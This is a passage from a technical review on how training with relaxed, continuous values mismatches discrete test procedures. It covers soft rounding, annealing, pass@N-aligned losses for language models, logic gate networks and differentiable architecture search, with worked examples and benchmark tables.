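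This follows from the softmax, in which q changes with L0 − L1 at a rate of q·(1 − q)/T. When the two losses are tied, this rate is 1/(4T), which is 25 at a temperature of 0.01 and 250 at 0.001. Away from a tie, q is so close to 0 or 1 that the rate is almost zero. A low-temperature softmax therefore produces long, nearly flat stretches separated by steep steps. In the bridge problem at temperature 0.01, the slope with respect to p2 is about −150 at p2 = 1/3. Larger problems chain many such steps, one for each rounded entry, and the chain rule multiplies their rates.

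Bu and Shin repeated their ranking experiment with soft rounding at temperatures of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Lower temperatures gave fewer discordant pairs. This confirms that the method works as intended, but the result is close to guaranteed, because at very low temperatures the softened loss is nearly the rounded cost. The experiment also doesn't show whether training can lower the softened loss.

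Bu and Shin tested training with soft rounding on facility location, using the same instance for training and testing. At a temperature of 10, soft rounding had almost no effect. At 0.01 and 0.001, the training loss barely fell, which they attribute to higher curvature and less smooth gradients. At 0.1, the final answers were better in some cases. They call the idea preliminary and conclude that future methods will have to balance agreement with the test procedure against ease of training.

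The value 0.1 is specific to this experiment, because the softmax depends only on the loss difference divided by the temperature. If all the losses were multiplied by 100, a temperature of 10 would behave as 0.1 did. The method also needs more compute and memory per training step, because each step runs all the loss evaluations of a full rounding and backpropagates through them.

### Annealing toward zeros and ones

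If training ends at a vector of zeros and ones, there is nothing left to round. Ichikawa pursued this for PI-GNN, the solver that often got stuck at all zeros. The method adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = loss + γ · sum over i of [1 − (2·p_i − 1)^α],

where α is an even number. The experiments used α = 2, for which each term in the sum equals 4·p_i·(1 − p_i). This is 0 when p_i is 0 or 1, and 1 when p_i is one half. A negative γ therefore rewards fractional values and a positive γ penalizes them.

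This penalty changes the loss only between the corners. The function 2p² − p, used earlier as an example of a harmful dip, is the loss p with the penalty added at γ = −1/2. The early part of the schedule, where γ is negative, therefore deliberately creates the kind of dip that makes rounding unsafe. A positive γ adds concavity in each entry, so an entry-wise concave loss stays entry-wise concave.

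Training starts with a negative γ and raises it by 0.001 at every update. For maximum independent set, Ichikawa started at −20, so γ reached zero after 20,000 updates. When γ is −20, the penalty has a slope of −80 at p_i = 0, which pushes the soft values away from the all-zeros solution. Training stops when the loss has settled and the penalty is almost zero.

On the bridge problem, the new loss at γ = −1 is convex and has a single minimum at (0.6, 0.6). As γ rises to −0.5, the minimum moves to (1,1), and it stays there. If descent follows the moving minimum, it finds the optimum from every starting point, including those where plain descent ended at (0,0).

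But a small change to the problem makes the same schedule fail. Suppose the bridge has three parts that cost 1 each, and the finished bridge earns 3.5. Building all three gives the lowest cost, −0.5. The multilinear relaxation is

p1 + p2 + p3 − 3.5·p1·p2·p3.

With all entries at one half, the slope in each direction is 1 − 3.5/4 = 0.125, so lowering the entries slightly reduces the loss. At γ = −1, the single minimum has all three entries at about 0.47. As γ rises, they shrink together, reaching zero at γ = −0.25. Training therefore ends with a soft solution that is already discrete, but every entry is zero, so nothing is built. Iterative rounding from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) would have built the whole bridge, but annealing first moves every soft solution toward the center, so a good starting point gives no advantage.

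A positive γ can't fix this. Ichikawa proves that the minimizers of the new loss converge to the best discrete solutions as γ grows without limit, but this applies to the global minimum, which descent may not find. The penalty's slope is 4γ at p_i = 0 and −4γ at p_i = 1. Once 4γ exceeds the improvement any single change could bring, every vector of zeros and ones is a local minimum. In the two-part bridge this happens at γ = 0.5, and beyond that even half a bridge is a local minimum.

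In the experiments, the annealed solver did much better than the plain one. The table gives the sizes of the independent sets found on random graphs with 10,000 nodes, as a fraction of the best size that theory predicts, so higher is better.

| Method | 20 neighbors per node | 100 neighbors per node |
|---|---|---|
| PI-GNN, simpler network | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same with annealing | 0.937 | 0.855 |
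| PI-GNN, GraphSAGE network | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| The same with annealing | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| Greedy algorithm based on node degrees | 0.891 | 0.848 |

On seven standard maximum cut graphs, the annealed solver reached 99.1 to 100 percent of the best known cut, compared with 98.0 to 99.0 percent for the plain solver.

All of the annealed soft solutions ended at 0 or 1 to within machine precision, and none broke a constraint, so the choice of threshold made no difference. But the best independent sets were still 3.7 and 7.6 percent below the predicted optimum. Because the discretization gap was zero, all of that shortfall came from converging to the wrong 0/1 assignment. The zeros in the table also suggest that much of the improvement has little to do with rounding. The plain solver had converged to an all-zeros solution, which selects no nodes, and rounding that solution better would not have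 been a success of training.

### Scoring discrete choices during training

Soft rounding and annealing both compute the loss at fractional values for most of the run. Another option is to compute it at zeros and ones and use the fractional values only to compute the gradient. *Differentiable Integer Linear Programming* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the constraints of integer linear programs, which minimize a weighted sum of yes-or-no decisions subject to linear constraints. Its method, DiffILO, adds random noise to each soft value so that the result is above one half with probability equal to the soft value. It rounds the noisy values to check whether they break a constraint, but computes the size of the penalty from the unrounded ones.

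Suppose at most one of two decisions may be 1. Noisy values of (0.7, 0.6) round to (1,1), which breaks the constraint, and the penalty is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. Noisy values of (0.9, 0.4) also add up to 1.3, but they round to (1,0), so there is no penalty. Geng and colleagues' method found more valid solutions, and better ones, than networks trained to imitate a conventional solver. Training was also 13.2 times faster on average, mainly because it didn't need solved examples. But the loss averages over independent draws, so it fits random sampling better than iterative or greedy rounding.

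The decomposition method of Karalias and colleagues goes further and evaluates the whole objective on valid answers. It trains on a weighted average of the objective over a list of these answers and returns the best answer in the list. Gradients flow through the weights, and the loss needs no penalty for broken constraints.

Suppose we must open two of four sites and the soft solution is (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1). The decomposition gives this list, with made-up costs:

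| Sites opened | Weight | Cost | Weight after one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Near this point, the four weights are 1 − p3, p1 + p3 − 1, p2 + p3 − 1 and p4. The loss is the sum of these weights times their costs, and its slopes in the four soft values are 6, 6, −8 and 4. The soft values must still add up to 2, so we subtract the average slope, which leaves 4, 4, −10 and 2. A step of size 0.05 then gives (0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0).

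The loss almost halves, but the best answer in the list gets worse. Before the step, the program would have opened sites 3 and 4 at a cost of 4. Afterward, that pair is no longer in the list, and the lowest cost in it is 6. The step raised site 3's value because the most heavily weighted pair, sites 1 and 2, has a high cost without site 3. To keep the total at 2, it lowered the other three values, including site 4's. Using the same list in training and testing therefore doesn't completely remove the mismatch, because training lowers the average cost over the list while the test returns the minimum.

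The follow-up by Rafiey and colleagues instead builds the list with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimizing over a region without leaving it. The network can output any vector, including one that is not an average of valid answers.

1. Take the valid choice with the highest total of soft values as the current estimate.
2. Subtract the estimate from the network's output. The difference shows which entries are still too low or too high.
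3. Find the valid choice with the highest total of these differences.
4. Move the estimate toward that choice, as far as brings it closest to the output. The fraction moved becomes the new choice's weight, and the old weights shrink in proportion.
5. Repeat until the list has the planned length.

Given the output (0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1), the algorithm starts with sites 1 and 2, so its first estimate is (1, 1, 0, 0). The output minus this estimate is (−0.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1), which is largest at sites 3 and 4, so the algorithm adds that pair. The best step is a quarter of the way toward it, which gives (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25). The differences are now largest at sites 1 and 3, and the algorithm moves 0.16 of the way toward that pair. The three pairs then have weights of 0.63, 0.21 and 0.16, in the order they were chosen, and the estimate is (0.79, 0.63, 0.37, 0.21), fairly close to the output.

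The loss is again the weighted average cost, plus a multiple of the squared distance between the output and the estimate. The algorithm solves one simple selection problem per choice, whereas the general form of the 2025 method may need many. But neither method uses costs to build the list. Costs affect only the gradient, which shifts weight among the choices on the list, so a good choice that the soft values don't put there gets no direct credit.

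Rafiey and colleagues compared the two methods on maximum coverage, without any further search after the network. Higher coverage is better.

| Training and test procedure | 50 of 500 sets | Seconds | 100 of 1,000 sets | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, iterative rounding | 41,273 | 120 | 81,166 | 120 |
| Decomposition (2025) | 41,248 | 1.1 | 81,357 | 1.9 |
| Frank–Wolfe (2026) | 42,172 | 0.6 | 83,559 | 0.9 |
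| Ordinary greedy algorithm, no training | 44,598 | 0.1 | 88,685 | 0.5 |

The first row is a version of the older pipeline, with the mismatch Bu and Shin described. The 2025 method covered about as much, so its main gain was in speed. The Frank–Wolfe version covered 2 to 3 percent more. All three methods did worse than the greedy algorithm. The networks also differ, so these figures don't measure the effect of alignment alone.

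The results were better on the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. On a standard benchmark, the Frank–Wolfe method's answers were on average 26.4 percent above the best known cost. The closest neural competitor averaged 26.8 percent and took almost eight times as long. The freedom to output any vector was a drawback on this problem, because outputs far from the valid region decomposed into poor assignments when test problems differed strongly from the training problems. Rafiey and colleagues therefore added a step that brings outputs approximately back to the valid region. Leaving out such a step did no harm on maximum coverage.

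For the travelling salesperson problem, the training cost includes a longer test procedure. The network's output becomes a weighted list of spanning trees, and Christofides's classical method turns each tree into a tour by pairing up the nodes that have an odd number of edges and skipping repeated visits. The cost of a tree is the length of the resulting tour, so training favours trees that lead to short tours, even if the trees are not the shortest. With a learned version of the pairing step, the tours were 1.4 percent longer than optimal for 50 cities and 7.4 percent longer for 1,000. On the 1,000-city problems, the conventional heuristic LKH3 came within 1.3 percent of optimal in about a ninth of the time.

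### Language models that draw many answers

Language models can have a similar mismatch. Fine-tuning usually raises the probability of one correct answer to each question, but people may sample many answers and keep one that passes a test, such as a proof checker or software tests. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct.

Suppose we compare two models by their chances of solving each of two problems in a single draw. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the chance of the correct answer.

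| Chances on the two problems | Cross-entropy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.355 | 0.455 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 and 0.04 | 2.414 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

The first model has the lower loss but does worse over 64 draws. Its 90 percent chance on the easy problem is far higher than necessary with 64 draws, and its 1 percent chance on the hard problem is too low.

This is a discordant pair in the sense used earlier, but the cause is different. Every answer a language model samples is already discrete text, in training and in use, so nothing has to be rounded and there is no discretization gap. On a single problem, pass@N always rises with p, so lowering the cross-entropy also raises pass@N. For language models, the conflict arises because training effort has to be divided among several problems, whereas in the bridge problem one instance was enough to produce it.

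Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) proposed changing the loss to suit pass@N in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to give direct answers to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. Over four passes through the training data, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 4.4 to 7.4 percent, while pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 percent. The model had come to put very high probability on its most likely answers, many of which were wrong, so further draws tended to repeat the same mistakes. The test problems were not in the training data, so some of the effect may be ordinary overfitting, which the bridge example excludes.

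They illustrate the conflict with one model that always solves one problem and never solves another, and a second model that solves each 10 percent of the time. The first model has the higher pass@1, but the second has the higher pass@N when N is large. Cross-entropy would also favor the second model, because the first model's loss on the problem it never solves is −ln 0, which is infinite. For cross-entropy to favor the model with the worse pass@N, that model needs a small but positive chance of solving the neglected problem, as in the table above.

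Chen and colleagues replaced −ln p with the negative logarithm of the chance of success over N draws. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive the same loss as one case of a general recipe. They treat the test procedure as a function that turns the model's probabilities into the probabilities of the final result, and train on the latter. For pass@N the steps are short:

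1. As with random sampling earlier, the chance of at least one success is s = 1 − (1 − p)^N.
2. A small change in p changes s by N·(1 − p)^(N−1) times as much.
3. The gradient of −ln s is therefore −[N·(1 − p)^(N−1) / s] times the gradient of p.
4. The gradient of −ln p is −(1/p) times the gradient of p.
5. Dividing one by the other gives the weight by which to multiply the usual gradient:

w = N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

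With N = 1 the weight is always 1, so the loss reduces to cross-entropy. With N = 64 the weight is 0.72 at p = 0.01, 0.21 at p = 0.04, 0.00001 at p = 0.2 and effectively zero at p = 0.9. Training therefore gives almost no weight to problems that 64 draws would solve anyway. The new loss is 0.37 for the first model in the table and 0.04 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

The same approach would fix the bridge example if the final answer came from 64 random draws. At (0.1, 0.4), the expected cost of the best of 64 draws has slopes of −1.96 in p1 and −0.49 in p2, while the ordinary loss has slopes of −0.2 and 0.7. Descent on the best-of-64 cost would therefore raise both probabilities until 64 draws almost certainly included the whole bridge. Random sampling is easier to build into training than rounding because its expected result changes smoothly with the probabilities.

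Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another small open model, on MATH. All versions began with two passes of ordinary training and then continued with different losses. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Loss | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.8 (1.6) | 29.6 (2.0) | 46.3 (2.2) | 59.8 (2.2) |
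| pass@4 | 15.2 (1.6) | 30.5 (2.1) | 49.2 (2.2) | 63.8 (2.1) |
| pass@16 | 14.5 (1.6) | 30.1 (2.1) | 50.9 (2.2) | 66.2 (2.1) |
| pass@64 | 13.5 (1.5) | 28.5 (2.0) | 49.4 (2.2) | 67.6 (2.1) |

In each column, the best result comes from the loss built for that number of draws. Training for 64 draws raised pass@64 by 7.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.3. If the test results were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 3.0 and 2.2 points, so the gain is fairly convincing and the drop could be chance. All versions probably answered the same problems, which would make the comparison more precise. But the standard errors are about what 500 test problems alone would produce, so they don't seem to include variation between training runs.

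Chen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in models that write out their reasoning. After five passes, their loss raised pass@64 from 60.9 to 64.3 percent and lowered pass@1 from 9.9 to 7.8 percent, with standard errors of at most 0.6. In these models, the probability of the correct answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. There are far too many to add up, so Chen and colleagues estimated the probability from samples.

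Matching N to the number of test draws isn't always best. For formal proofs, Chen and colleagues trained for about 4,000 draws and tested with the same number, but success on the MiniF2F benchmark rose only from 37.4 to 38.7 percent. A proof succeeds only if every step does, so they also applied the weight to each step separately, with a much smaller N. The best single setting reached 39.5 percent. Pooling the draws of five models trained with different settings reached 43.6 percent, while the ordinary model reached 39.5 percent with the same total number of draws.

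### Majority votes and best-of-N

When no checker is available, people often draw N answers and take the most common one. Whether this picks the correct answer depends on p, the chance that a single draw is correct, and on how the remaining probability is split among wrong answers. With p = 0.4 and 64 draws, the correct answer is almost always the most common if each wrong answer has a 1 percent chance, but only about 4 percent of the time if a single wrong answer has a 60 percent chance.

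Ousherovitch and Tewari avoid this dependence by fixing a threshold k and counting a success when the correct answer appears at least k times. The weight follows from the same steps as before, with s now the chance of reaching the threshold:

w = k·C(N, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(N−k) / s,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of N. With three draws and k = 2, this simplifies to 6·(1 − p)/(3 − 2p). The weight is close to 2 for very hard problems, 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.9. In general it approaches k as p approaches zero, so a high threshold greatly magnifies the gradients from problems the model can hardly solve, and training becomes less stable.

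The evidence is weaker for majority voting than for pass@N. With 64 votes, the ordinary model solved 23.9 percent of the MATH problems and a model trained for 64 votes solved 24.9 percent, but one trained for 16 votes did best, at 26.2 percent. The standard errors are about 2 points. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that unstable gradients and a poor choice of k may be responsible. In a smaller experiment, they added a term that lowers the probability of rival words. Majority voting then solved 18.2 percent of problems, compared with 17.6 percent for the threshold loss and 16.2 percent for ordinary training. One would expect this order if the rivals matter, but the differences are small.

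In reinforcement learning, the loss uses the reward instead of a logarithm, so the weight for pass@N is N·(1 − p)^(N−1). This weight is close to N for very hard problems, which makes the gradients much noisier. The method still helped on MATH, where a model trained for 16 draws solved 40.0 percent of problems within 32 draws, compared with 35.8 percent after standard training.

Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, is the closest of these procedures to sampling in combinatorial optimization. Ousherovitch and Tewari weight each answer by N times the (N − 1)th power of the share of draws that score lower, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the best answers. They tested this by asking a protein-generating model for sequences whose tendency to repel water complemented that of a given protein. With a single draw, standard training gave an average reward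 of 7.3, and the best-of-N versions gave between 5.4 and 5.8. With 32 draws, the best-of-N versions did better, at about 9.9 compared with 8.9 for standard training.

In a simpler protein task, the best-of-N versions scored higher even with one draw, at 8.0 to 9.8 compared with 3.2 for standard training. Standard training had converged on a safe type of protein with a moderate reward, and the types between it and the best one had poor rewards. Rewarding the best of several draws helped the model get past those poor types, so the improvement came from better exploration as well as from a closer match between training and use.

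## Turning a relaxed network into a discrete one

In the problems so far, the zeros and ones were the answer. They can also specify a neural network, in which case rounding determines what the network computes. A *logic gate network* classifies images using only Boolean operations such as AND and OR, which makes it very fast on simple hardware. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built one that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.38 percent accuracy, taking about 6.5 billionths of a second per digit.

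Each unit takes two bits from the layer before it and applies one gate to them. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 gates to choose from. The last layer has one group of units per class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most ones. In the standard design the wiring is random and fixed, so only the gates need training. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025), an MNIST network with six layers of 64,000 units has about 10^462,382 possible gate assignments.

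Training therefore uses a relaxation, in which each gate has a smooth formula, such as a·b for AND, a + b − a·b for OR, and a + b − 2·a·b for XOR (which is 1 when exactly one input is 1). Each unit outputs a weighted average of all 16 formulas, with weights from a softmax over trained scores. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, a rule called argmax.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.4 on AND, 0.3 on OR and 0.3 on XOR.

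| Inputs | Mixture | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Argmax picks AND, although the mixture behaves more like OR. Kim (2026) points out in *Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks* that every gate and every mixture of gates has the form c0 + c1·a + c2·b + c3·a·b, so the 16 weights control only four coefficients. This mixture is 0.6·a + 0.6·b − 0.5·a·b, and OR is the gate with the nearest coefficients. Kim trains the four coefficients directly and then takes the nearest gate.

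### Near-certain gates and a bad network

This kind of mistake can happen even when one gate has almost all the weight. Gerlach proves that a perfectly trained relaxation with near-certain gates throughout can still round to a bad network.

Suppose a network has ten units, each with probability 0.1 on the constant 1 gate and 0.9 on the constant 0 gate. The network's output is 0.64 times the number of units at 1. It must predict a random bit that is 1 in 64 percent of cases, with squared error as the loss. The best prediction is the mean, 0.64, which has an expected loss of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304.

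In the relaxed network each unit outputs 0.1. The ten outputs add up to 1, so the prediction is 0.64, which further training could not improve. Argmax then sets every unit to 0, so the prediction drops to 0 and the loss rises to 0.64, which is 0.4096 above the optimum. The best discrete network has one unit at 1, so argmax matches it on nine of the ten units.

Making the units more certain doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 units that each assign probability 0.001 to the constant 1, every unit is 99.9 percent certain and the relaxed network is still optimal, but the excess loss is 0.4096. Gerlach's proof covers every continuous measure of uncertainty that is zero for a fully certain gate, and the same construction works for cross-entropy. All of this error belongs to the discretization gap, one of the three parts of the discrete optimality gap.

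Other rounding rules do better on the same soft solution. A random draw has exactly one unit at 1 with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.387, and is then optimal. Fixing the gates one at a time by conditional expected loss, which is iterative rounding applied to the expected loss of a random draw, always finds the optimum here:

- For unit 1, the expected excess loss is 0.336 at 0 and 0.664 at 1, so it becomes 0. Units 2, 3 and 4 also become 0.
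- For unit 5, the two choices tie at 0.287.
- If unit 5 becomes 0, only four units remain after unit 6 to supply the missing 1. Unit 6 then has an expected excess of 0.213 at 1 and 0.295 at 0, so it becomes 1.
- Once one unit is at 1, all later units become 0.

An average random draw has an excess loss of 0.369, so argmax did worse than picking gates at random.

Fixing gates by conditional expected loss is impractical for a real network, because computing it exactly means averaging over every way to choose the remaining gates. Gerlach considers using the relaxed network's loss instead, which takes one pass per candidate gate. But the two losses can differ a lot. At the start of the example, the relaxed loss is 0.2304 and the expected loss of a random draw is 0.599. The relaxed loss is also convex in each unit's probability, so the earlier guarantee for entry-wise concave losses doesn't apply.

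The proof doesn't establish how often trained networks fail this way. These networks add up the outputs of thousands of units per class, so many small changes could accumulate. But if every class score shifted by the same amount, the predicted class would stay the same.

### Architecture search, the earlier case

Researchers had met this problem in differentiable architecture search, which chooses among much larger parts of a network. *confopt* (2025), a software library for such methods, describes the best-known one, DARTS. DARTS trains a *supernet* in which each connection, or edge, computes a weighted sum of all candidate operations, such as a convolution or a *skip connection*, which passes its input on unchanged. After training, it keeps only the operation with the largest weight on each edge.

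Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, tested whether the operation with the largest weight is the most useful one. They fixed an edge to each of its operations in turn, trained the rest of the supernet until it converged again, and measured validation accuracy. Ranking the operations by accuracy often gave a different order from ranking them by weight, and some operations with small weights performed well. In a search space where each edge had only a skip connection and a convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of the edges.

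Wang, Cheng and colleagues also explain why skip connections get large weights. Neighboring edges in a trained supernet estimate roughly the same features. When they swapped edges at random, accuracy fell only from 88 to 81 percent, while swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, cut it from 93 to 10 percent. The input to an edge is already a blend of earlier estimates, so it tends to be more accurate than the output of a single convolution. The mixture's error is smallest when each operation's weight is proportional to the other's error variance. If the input has an error variance of 1 and the convolution has 3, the skip connection should get three quarters of the weight.

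That is a sensible weight in a mixture. But if every edge then keeps only its skip connection, the final network computes very little. As with the ten units, a set of choices can be bad even when each one looks right on its own.

Their alternative is a perturbation test:

1. Pick an edge at random.
2. Remove one of its operations, leave the others in place, and measure the supernet's validation accuracy. Do this for each operation.
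3. Keep the operation whose removal lowers accuracy most, and delete the others.
4. Train the remaining supernet for a few epochs, then move on to another edge.

Removing one operation disturbs the supernet less than removing all but one, so the test doesn't require retraining for every candidate. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the new selection rule lowered the test error of DARTS from 3.00 to 2.61 percent. It also lowered the error of two variants, from 2.67 to 2.54 percent and from 2.66 to 2.56 percent.

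Later work tries to make the final choice more reliable. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites an edge with eight operations whose top three weights were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170, so a difference of 0.002 decided which operation was chosen. It argues for training that spreads the weights further apart. According to *DNAD* (2025), the weights in a supernet all tend to stay moderate because every operation adds some accuracy. The paper's method deletes an operation only once that operation's weight falls below a small threshold, such as 0.01. *ZO-DARTS++* (2025) treats the weights as probabilities, draws three architectures from each supernet and retrains them.

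Retraining can repair some of the damage from a bad choice, but a logic gate network can't recover this way because, as Yousefi and colleagues note, logic gates have no weights of their own to retrain.

### Scoring gates by their effect on the loss

A perturbation test is practical for 14 edges but not for hundreds of thousands of gates. Gerlach instead estimates the effect of fixing a gate from the gradients that training already computes. For unit i and gate k, the score is the average over the data of

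(slope of the loss in the unit's output) × (output under gate k − current output).

A negative score predicts that fixing the gate will lower the loss. Gerlach compared these predictions with the change in loss measured after fixing one unit and leaving the rest of the network relaxed. The table gives rank correlations for the four convolutional layers of Compact-S, a small CIFAR-10 network. Entropy measures how evenly a unit's weight is spread over its gates, and is zero when one gate has all the weight.

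| Layer | Entropy, fixing the argmax gate | Score, fixing the argmax gate | Score, fixing the lowest-scoring gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.24 |

Entropy only weakly predicts the damage from rounding a unit, while the score predicts it well for the argmax gate. But when the score is also used to choose the gate, its correlation with the damage turns negative, so the choices with the best scores tended to do the most damage. In a second type of network, TreeLogicNet-S, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 for the argmax gate and from −0.36 to 0.45 for the lowest-scoring gate.

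This happens because the score assumes the loss keeps the slope it has at the current output. Suppose the loss is (a − 0.5)², the unit's output a is 0.4, and a candidate gate would raise it to 1. The slope is −0.2, so the predicted change in loss is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. The actual change is +0.24, because the output overshoots the minimum. Since the score multiplies the slope by the distance moved, picking the lowest score favors gates that move the output far, where this assumption is least accurate. In Gerlach's measurements, the median squared change in output was 0.42 for the lowest-scoring gate and 0.0000029 for the argmax gate.

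Correcting for curvature made the typical error much smaller, but the error still grew with distance. Restricting the choice to gates that move the output only slightly was not reliably better than argmax on separate data.

The ten-unit network shows another limit of the score. At the relaxed optimum the average slope is zero, so every gate has a score of zero. Correcting for curvature would favor the constant 0 for each unit, because moving one output from 0.1 to 0 changes the prediction less than moving it to 1. Each choice is correct as long as the other nine units stay relaxed, but making all ten at once gives the bad network.

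### Training with one gate at a time

Another approach is to use discrete gates during training, so that less has to change afterward. Yousefi and colleagues do this with *Gumbel noise*. For each gate, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, adds −ln(−ln u) to the gate's score, and uses the gate with the highest total. This selects each gate with its softmax probability, so the unit with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would use AND in about 40 percent of training passes.

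The selection jumps from one gate to another, so it has no useful gradient. The program therefore uses the straight-through method, as Le and Ngo did for their landmarks. It takes the gradient from a softmax mixture of all the gates, with the same noise added to their scores as in the selection.

In the ten-unit network, this changes what training minimizes. The relaxed loss was lowest with every unit at 0.1. A random discrete network has an expected loss of 0.599 at that setting, and other settings give a much lower expected loss. A short calculation shows that every local minimum of the expected loss has exactly one unit at 1, which is the optimum. Straight-through gradients only approximate the slope of the expected loss, so training may not follow that slope exactly.

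Yousefi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers of 256,000 units. A network trained the standard way could lose about 3 points of accuracy when it was made discrete. The new method cut this gap by 98 percent and reached the standard network's best discrete accuracy 4.5 times as fast. About half of the standard network's gates were still roughly as uncertain as before training, compared with none under the new method. The standard network was still improving when its 48 hours of computing time ran out, so some of its uncertain gates might have settled with more training.

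They attribute the improvement mainly to the noise. Averaged over the noise, the loss of a soft mixture is approximately the original loss plus

(π² / (12·T²)) × (sum of the loss's second derivatives in the scores),

where T is the temperature. Lowering this total favors flat regions of the loss, where a change to the gates should do little harm. When they kept the noise but used soft mixtures throughout, the gap still shrank, though less than with discrete gates.

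Kim (2026) disputes this explanation in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*. The formula assumes a soft mixture, but the method computes its loss with a single gate. Kim also splits the discretization gap into two parts. The *selection gap* is the change in accuracy from replacing the mixtures with single gates, and the *computation gap* is the further change from evaluating those gates on bits instead of fractions. For example, if both inputs are 0.6, the smooth AND gives 0.36, but rounding both inputs to 1 makes the Boolean AND give 1. The computation gap is zero when the network's inputs are bits.

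To separate the two possible causes, Kim trained six-layer networks with and without noise, using either soft mixtures or single gates. The inputs were bits, so only the selection gap remained. The table gives the gaps in percentage points at a temperature of 2, and the largest gaps are from the last 80 percent of training. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy over five temperatures from 0.05 to 2.

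| Gates in training | Final gap, MNIST | Largest gap, MNIST | Largest gap, CIFAR-10 | Discrete accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.6 | 24 | 9 | 50.7–58.2% |
| Mixture with noise | 2.1 | 40 | 0.4 | 52.6–58.0% |
| Single gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.9–58.1% |
| Single gate with noise | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 18.9–58.4% |

On MNIST, noise made the gap larger for mixtures, and using single gates removed it with or without noise. Kim attributes this to hedging, where a mixture can reach a low loss by blending gates that would each do badly alone. But on CIFAR-10, noise alone reduced the largest gap from 9 points to 0.4. This agrees with Yousefi and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, so Kim's conclusion that noise alone doesn't reduce the gap seems too general.

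The last column matters more for the final network. Every method reached about 58 percent at its best temperature, even though the gaps during training were very different. A zero selection gap means that the network is as accurate in use as it was in training, but the selected gates may be no better than those another method selects.

Single gates with noise did very badly at temperatures of 0.1 and below. Kim argues that almost all of the gradient then goes to whichever gate the noise selected, which reinforces bad early draws. However, Yousefi and colleagues reached 56.6 percent on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 0.05 and 54.7 percent at 0.01. They needed about 600,000 and 970,000 steps to come within 1 percent of those figures, whereas Kim's CIFAR-10 runs lasted 60,000 steps. Low temperatures may therefore make training very slow rather than make it fail, although the two groups also used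 networks of different sizes.

Kim's remedy, CAGE, lowers the temperature used for the gradient from about 3 toward 0.5 as the average probability of the top gate rises. Changing this temperature doesn't affect which gate the unit uses, so it doesn't reopen the selection gap. With CAGE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 57.6 and 58.6 percent across all starting temperatures tested, with or without noise.

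Kim's paper on polynomials gives another example of a zero gap without better accuracy. One method stores the four coefficients and uses the nearest gate in both training and deployment, so the network doesn't change after training. It reached 56.0 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.1 percent for the standard mixture. The coefficient of a·b distinguishes AND from OR, but it gets a gradient only when both inputs are 1, about a quarter of the time. A second method averages all the gates during training, giving more weight to those nearest the stored coefficients, so this coefficient can learn from every example. It had a gap of up to 0.2 points on the main datasets, but its accuracy was higher, at 59.0 percent.

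Kim also found a problem with mixtures that has little to do with rounding. Every gate has an opposite that outputs 1 where the gate outputs 0, so an equal mixture of all 16 gates always outputs one half. The mixture's slope in both inputs is therefore zero, and no gradient reaches the layers below. At 12 layers, the standard mixture lost 37.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the second polynomial method lost 0.5. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) also traces vanishing gradients and discretization errors to the 16-weight mixture, and proposes a four-parameter version that needs 8.5 times fewer training steps. In Kim's MNIST test, however, that version reached 78 percent accuracy, while the standard mixture reached 98 percent.

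Hard choices during training have not always helped. *DASH* (2026) searches for language model designs in which each layer uses either full attention or a linear form that takes less compute. It tested a straight-through version in pilot runs but dropped it because it brought no consistent improvement.

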